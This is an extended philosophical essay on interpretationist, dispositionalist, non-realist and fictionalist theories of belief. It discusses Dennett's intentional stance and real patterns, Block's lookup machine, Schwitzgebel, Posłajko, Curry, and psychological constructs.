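A man may believe that a plane won't land on his roof, though his brain probably contains no sentence to that effect. We can tell that he believes it because he sits calmly indoors and would laugh at anyone who told him to get out. Dennett thinks we should understand all belief this way. On his view, which is a version of interpretationism, a person has beliefs because we can predict what she does by attributing them to her, whatever form they take in her brain.

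Davidson held another version. He imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language and has to work out her beliefs and the meanings of her words together, by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of her. He thought that such an interpreter, given all the evidence, could learn everything there is to learn about her beliefs.

### The intentional stance

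In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use what we know about its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To predict what the clock would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium, they would have to return to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

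When we attribute beliefs and desires to a system, we start by assuming that it is perfectly rational and lower our expectations when we have to. It ought to believe the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available, and to want food, comfort, survival and whatever it thinks will get them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually appeals mostly to true beliefs. Suppose a host believes that a traveller's plane lands at three when it actually lands at four. He may believe this because he correctly believes that she told him so and that she is careful about such things.

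Dennett concludes that a believer is just a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way. Believing that the plane lands at three consists in being a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He still calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, because whether the intentional stance successfully predicts something's behaviour doesn't depend on our choice to take it.

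Robert Nozick objected that Martians with superhuman knowledge of physics could predict our every movement without attributing beliefs to us, so perhaps we are believers only to observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing a real pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares, without realising that he could have moved them quite differently, or that a colleague could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market.

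### Nine hundred dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tries to say what makes a pattern real. He starts with a rectangle of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the rectangle contains five black bars. A computer then changes some of the dots at random.

Copying the rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Giving the rule for the bars and then recording which dots break it may take fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anybody finds that description. He adapted this from Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series itself can reproduce it.

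The saving depends on the fraction *p* of dots that break the rule. With an efficient code, recording the exceptions takes about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Dots that break the rule | Bits to record them | Bits left for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 dots) | 73 | 827 |
| 5% (45 dots) | 258 | 642 |
| 25% (225 dots) | 730 | 170 |
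| One third (300 dots) | 826 | 74 |
| 50% (450 dots) | 900 | 0 |

The last column gives the length at which a rule would stop making the description shorter. "Ten black, ten white, repeat" is short enough to help when a quarter of the dots break it. When half of them do, the bars have disappeared and even the shortest rule would make the description longer.

These figures assume a good code. Dennett's example of a shorter description lists the exceptions by number, as in "dots 57, 88". A number up to 900 takes about ten bits, so listing nine exceptions takes about 90 bits, but listing 225, a quarter of the dots, would take about 2,250, far more than copying the whole rectangle. Yet Dennett says anyone can see the bars even when that many dots are wrong. The bars count as real because a better code exists, even if nobody looking at them knows that code.

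Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, gives a smaller example of the balance between rule and exceptions. He compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each error and nothing for the word "repeat". Repeating 01 eight times needs two bits for the rule and ten for errors. Repeating 01101111 twice needs eight and two, and copying the string needs sixteen. The second description is the shortest of these, at ten bits. But repeating 01101110 twice reproduces the string exactly and needs only eight, so an observer can have a real pattern without having the best one.

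We can't tell which patterns exist from what we notice. If someone translated the dots into a row of letters and numbers, we would probably see no pattern, even though the data would be the same. Our interests affect which patterns we use. A person who wants an exact copy needs every exception, while someone who wants to recognise the bars can ignore them all. Richard Rorty thought that the pattern in folk psychology, too, existed only for the observer. Dennett answers that astrologers also think they see patterns in human affairs, but that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, although people have by selling them.

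### From cells to a chess player

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how much work a higher-level description can save. It uses a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. If exactly two of them are on, the cell stays the same at the next tick. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off.

Suppose three cells in a horizontal line are on and all the cells around them are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three neighbours on, so they come on. The line is now vertical, and at the next tick it will be horizontal again.

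Another arrangement, of five cells, is called a glider. After four ticks it has the same shape but is one cell further along a diagonal. No cell ever moves, yet anyone watching sees a glider cross the screen and can predict where it will be in a hundred ticks without working out what any cell will do. Another arrangement, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predictions based on these patterns can fail, because a few stray cells can wreck a glider, whereas applying the rule to every cell always gives the right result.

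In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and eaters and program it to play chess against itself. One estimate is that a self-reproducing computer of this kind would need 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre across, the screen would be about three kilometres wide, and the machine would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it. An observer who knew how to read the glow as chess could predict the machine's next move by looking for a good one. If she couldn't read it as chess, Dennett says, she would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Her prediction from chess could still be wrong, either because the program plays badly or because debris drifts in and breaks the machine.

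Treating the machine as a chess player mainly saves this observer work rather than bits. The starting arrangement and the rule for cells already describe the machine's whole history in far less space than a list of every cell at every tick. But to predict anything from that description, she would have to know the state of every cell at the start and do an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett's criterion measures only the length of a description, not the work of using it, although his case for the intentional stance depends on both.

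### What produces the pattern

Fodor would expect the neat pattern in people's behaviour to come from an equally neat one in their brains, made of sentences in a language of thought. The bars came about like that, since a computer printed perfect bars and random errors then obscured them. But Dennett shows that similar bars can come from a much less orderly process. He scattered dots so that they were thickest around five positions and thinned out gradually on either side. Then he repeatedly picked a small group of dots at random and gave them all the colour of the majority, which produced sharp edges without a sharp-edged original.

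He thinks that language may sharpen beliefs in the same way. If the host's wife asks when the plane lands, he says "three", though until then he may only have been ready to set off after lunch and to worry if he was still at home by half past two. After saying it, he is more likely to act as though he had thought exactly that. This account is plausible for some beliefs, but it doesn't fit the host's very well, since he originally learned the time as a number. It also doesn't show that Fodor is wrong about how people reason. In 1981, Dennett expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct, if people interpreted the idea loosely enough. He insisted only that we could doubt the pattern in the brain without doubting the one in behaviour.

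### Ella and her two interpreters

Suppose two people, Brown and Jones, have each attributed a set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both can predict most of what she does, but the sets differ in places, so their predictions sometimes differ too. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

If she does, Dennett wouldn't conclude that Brown understood her and Jones didn't, natural as that would be. Brown has made mistakes too, for example about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster, and he put them down to noise. Jones can do the same here. Evidence from Ella's brain in the last few seconds would favour Brown, but anyone who uses it has stopped relying on the intentional stance. If both interpretations do well over the years, and there is no pattern in which one is right when they disagree,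 Dennett thinks both patterns may be real and there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was hers.

The figures for the dots can be used to get a sense of how often this could happen. If Ella's behaviour is treated as the answers to 900 yes-or-no questions, and Jones is wrong about a third of them and Brown about 5%, then correcting Jones's predictions takes 826 bits and correcting Brown's takes 258, about 569 fewer. Brown's description is therefore shorter overall unless his interpretation takes at least 569 bits more to state than Jones's. Over the next 900 questions, Brown's corrections again take about 569 fewer bits, and he doesn't have to restate his interpretation. In the long run, his total description will be shorter for almost any amount of extra complexity in his interpretation.

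Dennett describes a similar contest between two people betting on dots. Jones, who uses the simpler, noisier rule, replies that it is easier to use and that he is getting just as rich. This is a good reason to use the rule, and if it takes fewer than 74 bits, the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion. But in 1981 Dennett had said that what someone believes depends on the most predictive interpretation, and Jones's interpretation is not the most predictive.

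For the choice to remain open, Brown and Jones must do almost equally well. Suppose each gets 5% of 900 yes-or-no questions wrong, or 45 questions. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 90 questions, and only if they are never both wrong. Someone who consulted both would then need only 90 bits to correct them, one for each disagreement, instead of the 258 she would need for either alone. She would know which answers about Ella were in doubt, but not which interpreter to believe.

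These calculations treat a mistake about suicide as no worse than one about lobster, which nobody who knew Ella would accept. They also can't show that there is no fact about what she believed on the disputed questions. Fodor would say there is one, because a particular sentence either was or wasn't in her belief box. To rule this out, Dennett has to assume that nothing beyond the best interpretations settles what a person believes, but that is what he and Fodor disagree about.

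In practice, two very different interpretations probably rarely fit the same behaviour equally well. In 1981, Dennett called the possibility negligible for people and cited John McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking. A short coded message may have two unrelated solutions, but this becomes less likely as the message gets longer.

Davidson thought that having several equally good interpretations was harmless, just as air can be at both 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius without its temperature being any less real. Dennett calls this analogy flawed because Fahrenheit and Celsius readings can be converted into each other and never lead to different forecasts, whereas the interpreters Brown and Jones sometimes bet on different outcomes.

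Comparing rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales seems flawed even when the interpretations lead to all the same predictions. The behaviour of the host who grumbled about the fog fits both the belief that the plane will land and the belief that it won't. If the plane does land, he was right on the first interpretation and wrong on the second, whereas a Fahrenheit reading and its Celsius equivalent are always either both right or both wrong.

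### Thermostats

Dennett counts something as a believer only if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict what it does. This excludes things that might otherwise qualify too easily, such as a lectern, which behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. The attribution doesn't help because we already knew the lectern would stay put.

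Dennett counts a thermostat as a believer. It turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. He admits that it has no concept of heat or boilers, and that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear complaints, a knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest supplier. The more we add, the harder it becomes to use the device for anything except heating a room, and the more its states seem to be about that room. Dennett finds no point at which it first represents the world, and he thinks that we differ from it only in degree, though very greatly.

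Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett could keep his theory without counting the thermostat as a believer. He proposes a "unity condition", on which we may attribute beliefs and desires only if they bring together behaviour that no simpler description covers. A sea animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That description covers everything it does, so we have no need to say that it wants food. But another animal might get food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. If we find nothing common to all these occasions except that the animal could do something to get food and did it, the condition allows us to say that it wants food.

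Bennett's condition is a clear improvement, and it fits well with the idea of shorter descriptions. The sentence "it closes the switch below 65 degrees" already covers what a thermostat does, and adding beliefs only makes the description longer. We should therefore compare a description that mentions beliefs with the best rival description, rather than with a complete list of events. Bennett's condition can also help decide what an animal believes. If a monkey's alarm call is always likely to send its companions up a tree, we have no reason to say that the monkey wants more than that. But if it calls on various occasions when its companions could use the news that a leopard is near, and not always by climbing, it is reasonable to say that it wants them to believe there is a leopard.

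### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do while only one is intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that matches the exchange so far and prints the next reply.

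We could predict the machine's replies from the intentional stance as well as we could predict a person's. If someone told it that the plane lands at three and the drive takes an hour, it would advise them to leave by two. But it seems wrong to say that the machine worked this out, or that it believes anything about the plane, because the people who wrote the list did the thinking.

One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose the person talking to it makes only fifty remarks, each chosen from a hundred sensible ones. That gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett points out that any system with behaviour as varied as ours has to work without storing a reply to every possible conversation, so his test severely limits what a believer can be like inside. Anything we meet that passes a demanding test of this sort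 will generate its answers from something much more compact than a list.

That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a particular thing has beliefs. It doesn't answer Block, who was asking whether intelligence consists in behaving in a certain way. If the impossible machine wouldn't be intelligent, then intelligence doesn't consist in behaviour, though behaviour might still be excellent evidence of it. Dennett can either accept that the machine would have beliefs or add a condition about how a believer produces its behaviour. The condition could be quite weak, since it need only rule out producing behaviour from a list, but adding it would mean giving up his claim that being predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer.

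### Languages and causes

The length of a description depends on the language, since a language could have a single short word for one particular jumble of dots. But no language can have short words for everything. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible rectangles and fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ messages of 800 bits or less, so in any language, fewer than one rectangle in 2⁹⁹ has a description that saves at least 100 bits. Someone whose language lacks a useful word can also define it once and then reuse it, so the advantage of one language over another is never more than the length of a dictionary. That could outweigh a saving of 74 bits on a single rectangle, but it matters much less for folk psychology, because we use the same vocabulary for everyone we meet.

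A short description may still fail to pick out a cause. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that we can describe any set of data as any pattern we like plus enough exceptions. In a version of his argument adapted to the dots, a machine prints bars and a second process alters some of them. The right alterations could make diagonal stripes a shorter description than bars, even though nothing is printing stripes. McAllister concludes that compression can't distinguish patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that don't. He finds that no other test can either, so he thinks all patterns have an equal claim to be real.

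That conclusion seems too generous. Most combinations of a pattern and its exceptions are longer than the data, which gives Dennett a principled reason to exclude them. Dennett also never required a real pattern to have a single cause of the same shape, as his sharpened bars show. But McAllister's argument does count against inferring, from the fact that attributing beliefs gives a short description of Ella's behaviour, that she has separate inner states that match the beliefs. Dennett doesn't make that inference. He thinks beliefs have causal powers because changing them changes what people do, which is the reason he gave about the "Free Lunch" sign.

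Tyler Millhouse has proposed a stricter standard, which takes account of the system that has the pattern. As the Santa Fe Institute explains, he argues that the more complex an interpretation we need to find a pattern in something, the less real the pattern is likely to be. He measures an interpretation's complexity by the length of the computer program that could carry it out. As an example of what can go wrong, the institute mentions a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which one way of analysing the measurements made parts of the brain appear active.

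On this standard, the host would clearly count as a believer if one lasting state of his brain led him to say "three", plan his route and leave by two, because a short program could identify that state as his belief about the plane. The standard may not exclude Block's machine either, unless the program also has to identify a state that plays the same role in one conversation after another. The machine's replies about the plane are scattered over a vast number of separate entries, but each entry also contains the conversation so far, and a program that could work out a person's beliefs from his words could do the same with the entry.

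## Beliefs as dispositions, fictions or social kinds

Dennett ties what a person believes to what an interpreter could predict. Another view leaves out the interpreter and ties belief to how a person is disposed to act, think and feel. The host would say "three" if his wife asked when the plane lands, would grow uneasy if he were still at home at half past two, and would be surprised to see the plane listed for four. Eric Schwitzgebel, who has defended a view of this kind since 2002, thinks that believing the plane lands at three is just having enough of these dispositions.

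### Plaid dungarees

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* uses the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will tend to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees a pair, and think less of a friend's taste if he buys one. Behaviourists counted only outward behaviour, such as what she says and wears. Schwitzgebel also counts her feelings and the conclusions she draws. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that these additions don't rescue dispositionalism.

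The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. She may keep quiet in front of a friend who is proud of his new pair. She may even wear some herself to put off an unwelcome suitor, and Schwitzgebel thinks being ready to do this is part of believing they are hideous. Nobody could write out the full list. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he suggests thinking of a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions we tend to associate with the belief.

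He calls his position a form of superficialism, because it makes belief depend entirely on facts near the surface, which include feelings but not brain states. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but she counts as an extravert because of how she acts and feels. Anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever their brain was like.

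Schwitzgebel argues mainly from what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina and Jordan would say, do and feel the same things about plaid dungarees, but Jordan's mind is built quite differently. Even if we said that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous and Jordan only "schmelieves" it, anyone buying them both birthday presents would want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. Since we rarely know how an acquaintance's mind is built, we would soon be using that word for everyone.

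On this view, the host's dispositions make it literally true that he believes the plane lands at three. He would have these dispositions even if nobody ever tried to interpret him. Schwitzgebel thinks we can say that the host left by two "because" he believed this, just as we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. He doesn't claim that beliefs are inner causes. He also doesn't need beliefs to be a natural kind, because he regards everyday categories as real enough even when they don't match scientific ones.

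### Saying one thing and doing another

Suppose a lecturer sincerely says that people of all races are equally intelligent, and can defend this with evidence. Yet he is more surprised when a black student makes a good point than when a white student does, and he expects less of black students' essays before he reads them. Schwitzgebel would say that he is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. He has many of the dispositions stereotypical of that belief and lacks many others, and once we have described them all, there is nothing left to find out about whether he believes it. If believing something meant having a sentence in a belief box, he should either believe it or not.

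Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum answered in 2018 that a mind can store its beliefs in separate compartments. The lecturer could have two contradictory beliefs, an egalitarian one that he uses when he speaks and plans, and a racist one that affects his unplanned reactions. We could then explain his behaviour by saying which belief he was using. They object that a dispositionalist can describe the behaviour but not explain it.

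Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make the same complaint about an old experiment on sorting cards. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. They suggest that people given the negative instruction form a belief that contains two negations, so when they see a spade, they have to work out that it is not a diamond and not a heart before sorting it. A dispositionalist can say that these people are disposed to sort slowly, but that is the fact to be explained.

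They also argue that a disposition causes nothing by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they think the corresponding event in a person is the activation of a mental representation. They doubt that a dispositionalist who accepts that representations play this role still has a different theory from theirs.

Schwitzgebel does not object to looking for representations, but he thinks finding them would teach us only about humans, or perhaps mammals. A general account of belief should also cover creatures built in other ways. He points out that studying extraversion at the level of dispositions does not make personality psychologists unscientific. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) adds that his opponents commit to too much detail about how the mind works. The host might have gone to his car because of a representation that the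 plane lands at three, that her flight gets in at three, or that she arrives on Thursday afternoon. His opponents have to say that there is a fact about which of these representations sent him there.

Part of this dispute is about the mind, namely whether representations containing negations slow people down when they sort cards. Schwitzgebel could accept that they do. He and his critics would still disagree about an alien that sorted cards at the same speed as people and made the same mistakes, but had no such representations. They could agree on everything the alien does and how it does it, and disagree only about whether to call its state a belief.

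Schwitzgebel hasn't always kept these two questions apart. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if someone found the one structure that people have when they believe their daughter is at school. But his argument about Trina and Jordan gives him no reason to abandon it, because Jordan would still lack the structure and we would still want a word for what the two have in common. His later position is more consistent, but no discovery about human brains could count against it.

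### A scholar and an inattentive student

Posłajko agrees with Schwitzgebel about when it is true to say that someone believes something. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), however, he holds that beliefs exist but are not real, a view he calls minimal non-realism.

Posłajko thinks it is easy to show that beliefs exist. The host says that the plane lands at three and plans his day around it, so he meets the ordinary standard for believing it, and at least one belief therefore exists. To be real, beliefs would have to meet a higher standard, which Posłajko takes from David Lewis's 1983 distinction between natural properties and other properties. For Lewis, a property is any set of actual or possible things, so Neptune and the host's left shoe share a property, just as all donkeys do. Only a few properties are natural. A natural property, such as an electric charge, makes the things that share it resemble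 one another and affects what they can do. Naturalness comes in degrees, so the properties that economists study can be fairly natural without being fundamental.

Posłajko uses this distinction to say what is real, though Lewis didn't. Curry explains in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* that Posłajko sets three conditions for a property to be real. The things that have the property must be objectively similar, it must help to causally explain what happens, and more basic properties must help to explain it. Posłajko doubts that beliefs meet any of these conditions.

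His example for similarity is a scholar and an inattentive student who both believe that Kennedy went to Harvard. We can imagine that the scholar knows when Kennedy arrived, who taught him and where he lived, while the student caught one sentence of a lecture and thinks Harvard is in New York. The scholar could use the belief to date a letter or expose a forgery, and the student could use it to answer a quiz question. We can infer very little about what else they have in common from the fact that they share this belief.

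Horowitz objects that they are functionally similar, because each is in a state that plays much the same role. Both would answer "Harvard" in the quiz. If both heard that everyone at Harvard had to pass a swimming test, both could conclude that Kennedy had passed one. Horowitz also thinks that, under Posłajko's definition, only properties with an inner essence can be natural. If so, no functional property could qualify, and Posłajko's conclusion about beliefs would follow trivially.

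Posłajko replies that some functional properties are natural and others are not. Being a valve and being a predator are both functional properties, but the many types of valve have nothing substantial in common beyond the definition, while predators seem to share a good deal besides hunting other animals. He thinks people who share a belief are more like valves, though he allows that the evidence could turn out otherwise.

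This is a fair reply, and it makes the dispute partly empirical. The similarity Horowitz points to doesn't settle the dispute, because answering "Harvard" and drawing the obvious conclusions is more or less what we mean by believing that Kennedy went there. A realist needs to find something more surprising that believers have in common.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that psychologists have found surprising generalisations about belief. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a very dull task, turning knobs, and then offered them $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those who got $1 later said they had liked the task more than those who got $20 did. The usual explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to think of themselves as good people who have lied for a dollar, and they get rid of the discomfort by coming to believe that the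 task was fun, so that they weren't lying.

Nobody could have worked this out from the meaning of "believe". If results like this hold up, they are evidence that belief in general is more like "predator" than "valve". But they don't make the scholar and the student much more alike, since the scholar would probably be disturbed to hear that Kennedy never went to Harvard, while the student would probably write it down without being troubled.

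Horowitz also considers the view that the scholar and the student have different beliefs. On this view, the contents of their beliefs differ in ways our ordinary reports don't capture, and every difference in what they are disposed to do matches a difference in what they believe. Posłajko thinks this is circular, because it defines beliefs by their effects and then uses them to explain those effects. It is also hard to know how finely to divide beliefs. Before visiting either city, Posłajko believed that Birmingham is north of Oxford. He still believed it after seeing both, and he believes it now that his memories of England are fading. He asks how anyone could tell whether the content of his belief has changed.

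Posłajko and Schwitzgebel disagree about very little in these cases except the word "real". Posłajko compares believers to heads of state, who certainly exist and whom diplomats have good reason to single out, although there is nothing very interesting to discover about all of them. Schwitzgebel would say that such a category is real enough. They do disagree about how ordinary people think of belief. Posłajko holds that people judge from someone's behaviour that he believes something, then mistakenly infer a stored inner state that causes the behaviour. Schwitzgebel thinks that people's ideas about belief conflict and that some of these ideas are superficialist. Researchers could investigate this disagreement by asking people about cases like Jordan's.

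A dispositionalist could also defend a stronger realism about beliefs than Schwitzgebel does. In *Dispositionalism and Realism* (2025), Brice Bantegnie argues that Posłajko's distinction between real and unreal begs the question against dispositionalism. Posłajko concedes that beliefs would be partly real if law-like generalisations linked their dispositions, and clearly real if the dispositions also had a shared basis inside the person. But he sees little evidence of such generalisations, and thinks that realists have to supply it. This disagreement is empirical, so psychologists could help to settle it.

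Posłajko's claim that beliefs cause nothing conflicts with Piotr Kozak's argument that a rule of reasoning can change how someone reasons only because she believes the rule is correct. Posłajko answers that people pick up ways of reasoning, and then improve them through others' criticism, without deciding to do either. He admits that this may be a serious drawback of his view. He would still like us to attribute beliefs to people, but in order to show how their actions were justified rather than what caused them.

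### Jan, Lena and the World Cup

Curry agrees with Posłajko that beliefs are not causes inside the believer, but he thinks they are real by Posłajko's own definition. Posłajko looked for what believers have in common, and Curry thinks he should have considered the people who attribute beliefs to them. In Curry's example, Alicja says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Her claim is true if both are disposed to act, think and feel in ways that fit her model of someone who expects Poland to qualify, and this fit is what Jan and Lena have in common. Alicja can predict how they will bet if she is right about them, but she may lose money by betting on their bets if she is wrong.

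Alicja's being right matters to Curry's argument, because false attributions can have effects too. People burned women as witches even though there were no witches. Posłajko makes a similar point about race. Even a good scientific account of how people sort one another into races wouldn't show that the people sorted into the same race have anything important in common. Curry answers that nobody predicted a woman's behaviour better by knowing about her magical powers, whereas Alicja predicts Jan and Lena better because they really do expect Poland to qualify, so their belief helps to explain her success.

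Curry compares beliefs to poisons. Poisons have little in common chemically, but they are alike in what they do to living things, and doctors and assassins have good reason to group them together. Likewise, beliefs are alike in what they do for the people who attribute them.

In an earlier paper, *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) argued that Schwitzgebel needs interpreters too. Dispositionalists have to explain why feeling revolted by plaid dungarees and thinking less of a friend who buys them are parts of one belief. If one inner state produces both dispositions, the belief might as well be that state, and the account is no longer superficial. If not, Curry thinks the dispositions belong together only because people have a model that groups them, and Schwitzgebel's stereotypes are models of this kind. He concludes that there could be no beliefs without interpreters,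 just as a peach wouldn't be nutritious if there were no digestive systems, even though it would contain the same chemicals.

So Curry denies that facts about belief are independent of interpreters, but he thinks an interpreter can still be mistaken about whether someone has the dispositions that the interpreter's own model requires. Two interpreters with different models can also both be right. A parishioner, for example, may believe one thing relative to the priest's model and something else relative to the deacon's. The two observers who disagreed about the host and the fog might both be right in this way.

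Schwitzgebel could accept that stereotypes determine which dispositions we are talking about, and add that the host could have had the same dispositions in a world without interpreters. Curry would agree about the dispositions but deny that the host would have had a belief, so this seems to be another disagreement about a word.

Posłajko replies that Curry confuses being able to attribute a property truly with being able to generalise from it. Many people are heads of state, but we learn very little from this about what else they share. Zawidzki defends a view close to Curry's, on which believing something is a social role like motherhood, maintained by a community's expectations. Posłajko agrees that it is a social role, but thinks it a very thin one. We tolerate many departures from what we expect of a believer, as with the man who may or may not bathe in a cold sea. Believing that the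 sea is cold may involve little more than saying so, or nodding when someone else does.

The comparison with heads of state works well as an objection in the case of poisons. If we learn that a bottle contains poison, we know that drinking it would do harm, but only because that is what "poison" means. To learn more, toxicologists have to study particular kinds of poison. In this respect poisons are more like valves than predators.

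The point about thin roles is less convincing. We can't predict where a body will go from its mass unless we also know what forces are acting on it, but nobody concludes that mass is not a natural property. Alicja likewise predicts what Jan will do by combining what he believes about Poland with what she knows about his fondness for betting. Posłajko could answer that physicists have exact laws for combining mass with force, while Alicja has only rough rules. Psychologists could measure how rough her rules are by comparing her predictions with those of someone who knows Jan's betting habits but not what he thinks of Poland's chances.

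Curry's account also leaves a problem about content. He says that Jan's belief is about Poland because Alicja represents it as being about Poland. But Alicja's representation must itself be about Poland, and if that depended on another interpreter, we would have to explain what makes that interpreter's representation about Poland. Curry admits that he assumes interpreters can represent things, and that this postpones the problem rather than solving it.

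### Beliefs as a story or a metaphor

Mental fictionalists treat talk about beliefs as a useful fiction. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, in *Unreal Beliefs: Editorial Introduction*, name Tamás Demeter, Ted Parent and Adam Toon among them. Sherlock Holmes never existed, but someone discussing the books is right to say that he lived in Baker Street and would be wrong to say that he lived in Leeds. Similarly, "The host believes that the plane lands at three" could be right within a story we tell about people's inner lives, even if he has no beliefs. Unlike Holmes, the host is a real person, and his actual behaviour determines what we should say about him.

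Fictionalists can also compare belief talk to metaphor. If we say that a man is carrying a heavy load, we may be telling the truth about his troubles although he isn't carrying anything. When we say that the host has the landing time in his head, we may likewise be describing what he is ready to do by talking as though he had a note stored there.

On either version, it isn't literally true that the host believes anything, so fictionalists don't grant that beliefs are real even in the least demanding sense. But they can accept that what we convey by the metaphor is true, and that the host's dispositions make it true whether or not anyone interprets him.

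Critics say that fictionalism, like eliminativism, refutes itself. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage doesn't believe there is a fire, while an audience member who shouts it probably does. People seem to need different attitudes to what they say in order to tell fiction from fact, but fictionalists deny that such attitudes are real. According to Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, Posłajko's view avoids this problem because he accepts that people have beliefs.

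A fictionalist can answer the charge of self-contradiction by describing how people behave when they pretend. Children playing shop accept leaves as money, but they don't try to buy bread with them on the way home. An actor who shouts "Fire!" as part of a play stays on stage, while an audience member who shouts it sincerely heads for the exit. We can describe these differences without mentioning any inner state of pretending, so fictionalists who appeal to pretence need not contradict themselves.

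But this answer makes fictionalism hard to maintain. If the children's dispositions make it literally true that they are pretending, it is unclear why the host's dispositions don't make it literally true that he believes something, as Schwitzgebel says. A fictionalist could reply that pretending is part of the fiction too. But then her claim that we engage in a fiction when we talk about beliefs would also be part of the fiction, and she would still have to say what we are literally doing.

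Metaphors may offer a better solution, because people can use them without pretending. Someone who says that the sun has gone down behind the church isn't pretending that the sun moves round the earth. The expression may come from a false picture of the sky, but we keep it because it is a useful way to say that it is getting dark. A fictionalist can say that belief talk also relies on a false picture and survives because it is useful. Like eliminativists, she still has to explain, without appealing to what speakers believe and intend, how they convey truths to one another.

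This version of fictionalism is very close to Posłajko's view. He also thinks that belief talk comes with a false picture of inner causes but tells us something true about people's dispositions. The two views differ over what a sentence like "The host believes that the plane lands at three" literally means. Posłajko says that the sentence is true and that the picture is a mistake people add to it. The fictionalist says that the picture is part of the literal meaning, so the sentence is false.

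## The constructs of scientific psychology

Psychologists have their own version of the dispute over whether a belief is an inner state or only a readiness to behave in certain ways. They use working memory, extraversion, anxiety and intelligence to explain what people do, and call each of these a construct, meaning an unobserved attribute that they infer from test scores or behaviour. They also publish figures for how well their explanations work. If those figures are good, the success argument might be stronger for constructs than for the host's belief about the plane.

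### Resistance and electrons

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) thought that psychologists should learn from the difference between how physicists use the words "resistance" and "electron". Giving a wire's resistance just means saying how much current will flow through it at a given voltage. Once someone has measured that, there is nothing left to find out about whether the resistance exists. But an electron is supposed to be a thing, and physicists' claims about electrons could be false even if all the measurements supporting them were right.

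MacCorquodale and Meehl called constructs like electrical resistance "intervening variables" and constructs like the electron "hypothetical constructs". Suppose a psychologist finds that rats run faster towards food the longer they have gone without it, and she writes an equation for their speed. If she calls the part of the equation that depends on the hours since the last meal "drive", then drive is an intervening variable, and anyone who accepts the equation has to accept drive. If she adds that drive is a chemical that builds up in the rat's brain, it becomes a hypothetical construct. The rats could run exactly as her equation predicts even if no such chemical existed.

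We can still learn something about the world from intervening variables. Physicists can measure an electric current by how much silver it deposits or by how far it moves a needle. No definition guarantees that these methods will give the same result, so physicists had to discover that they do.

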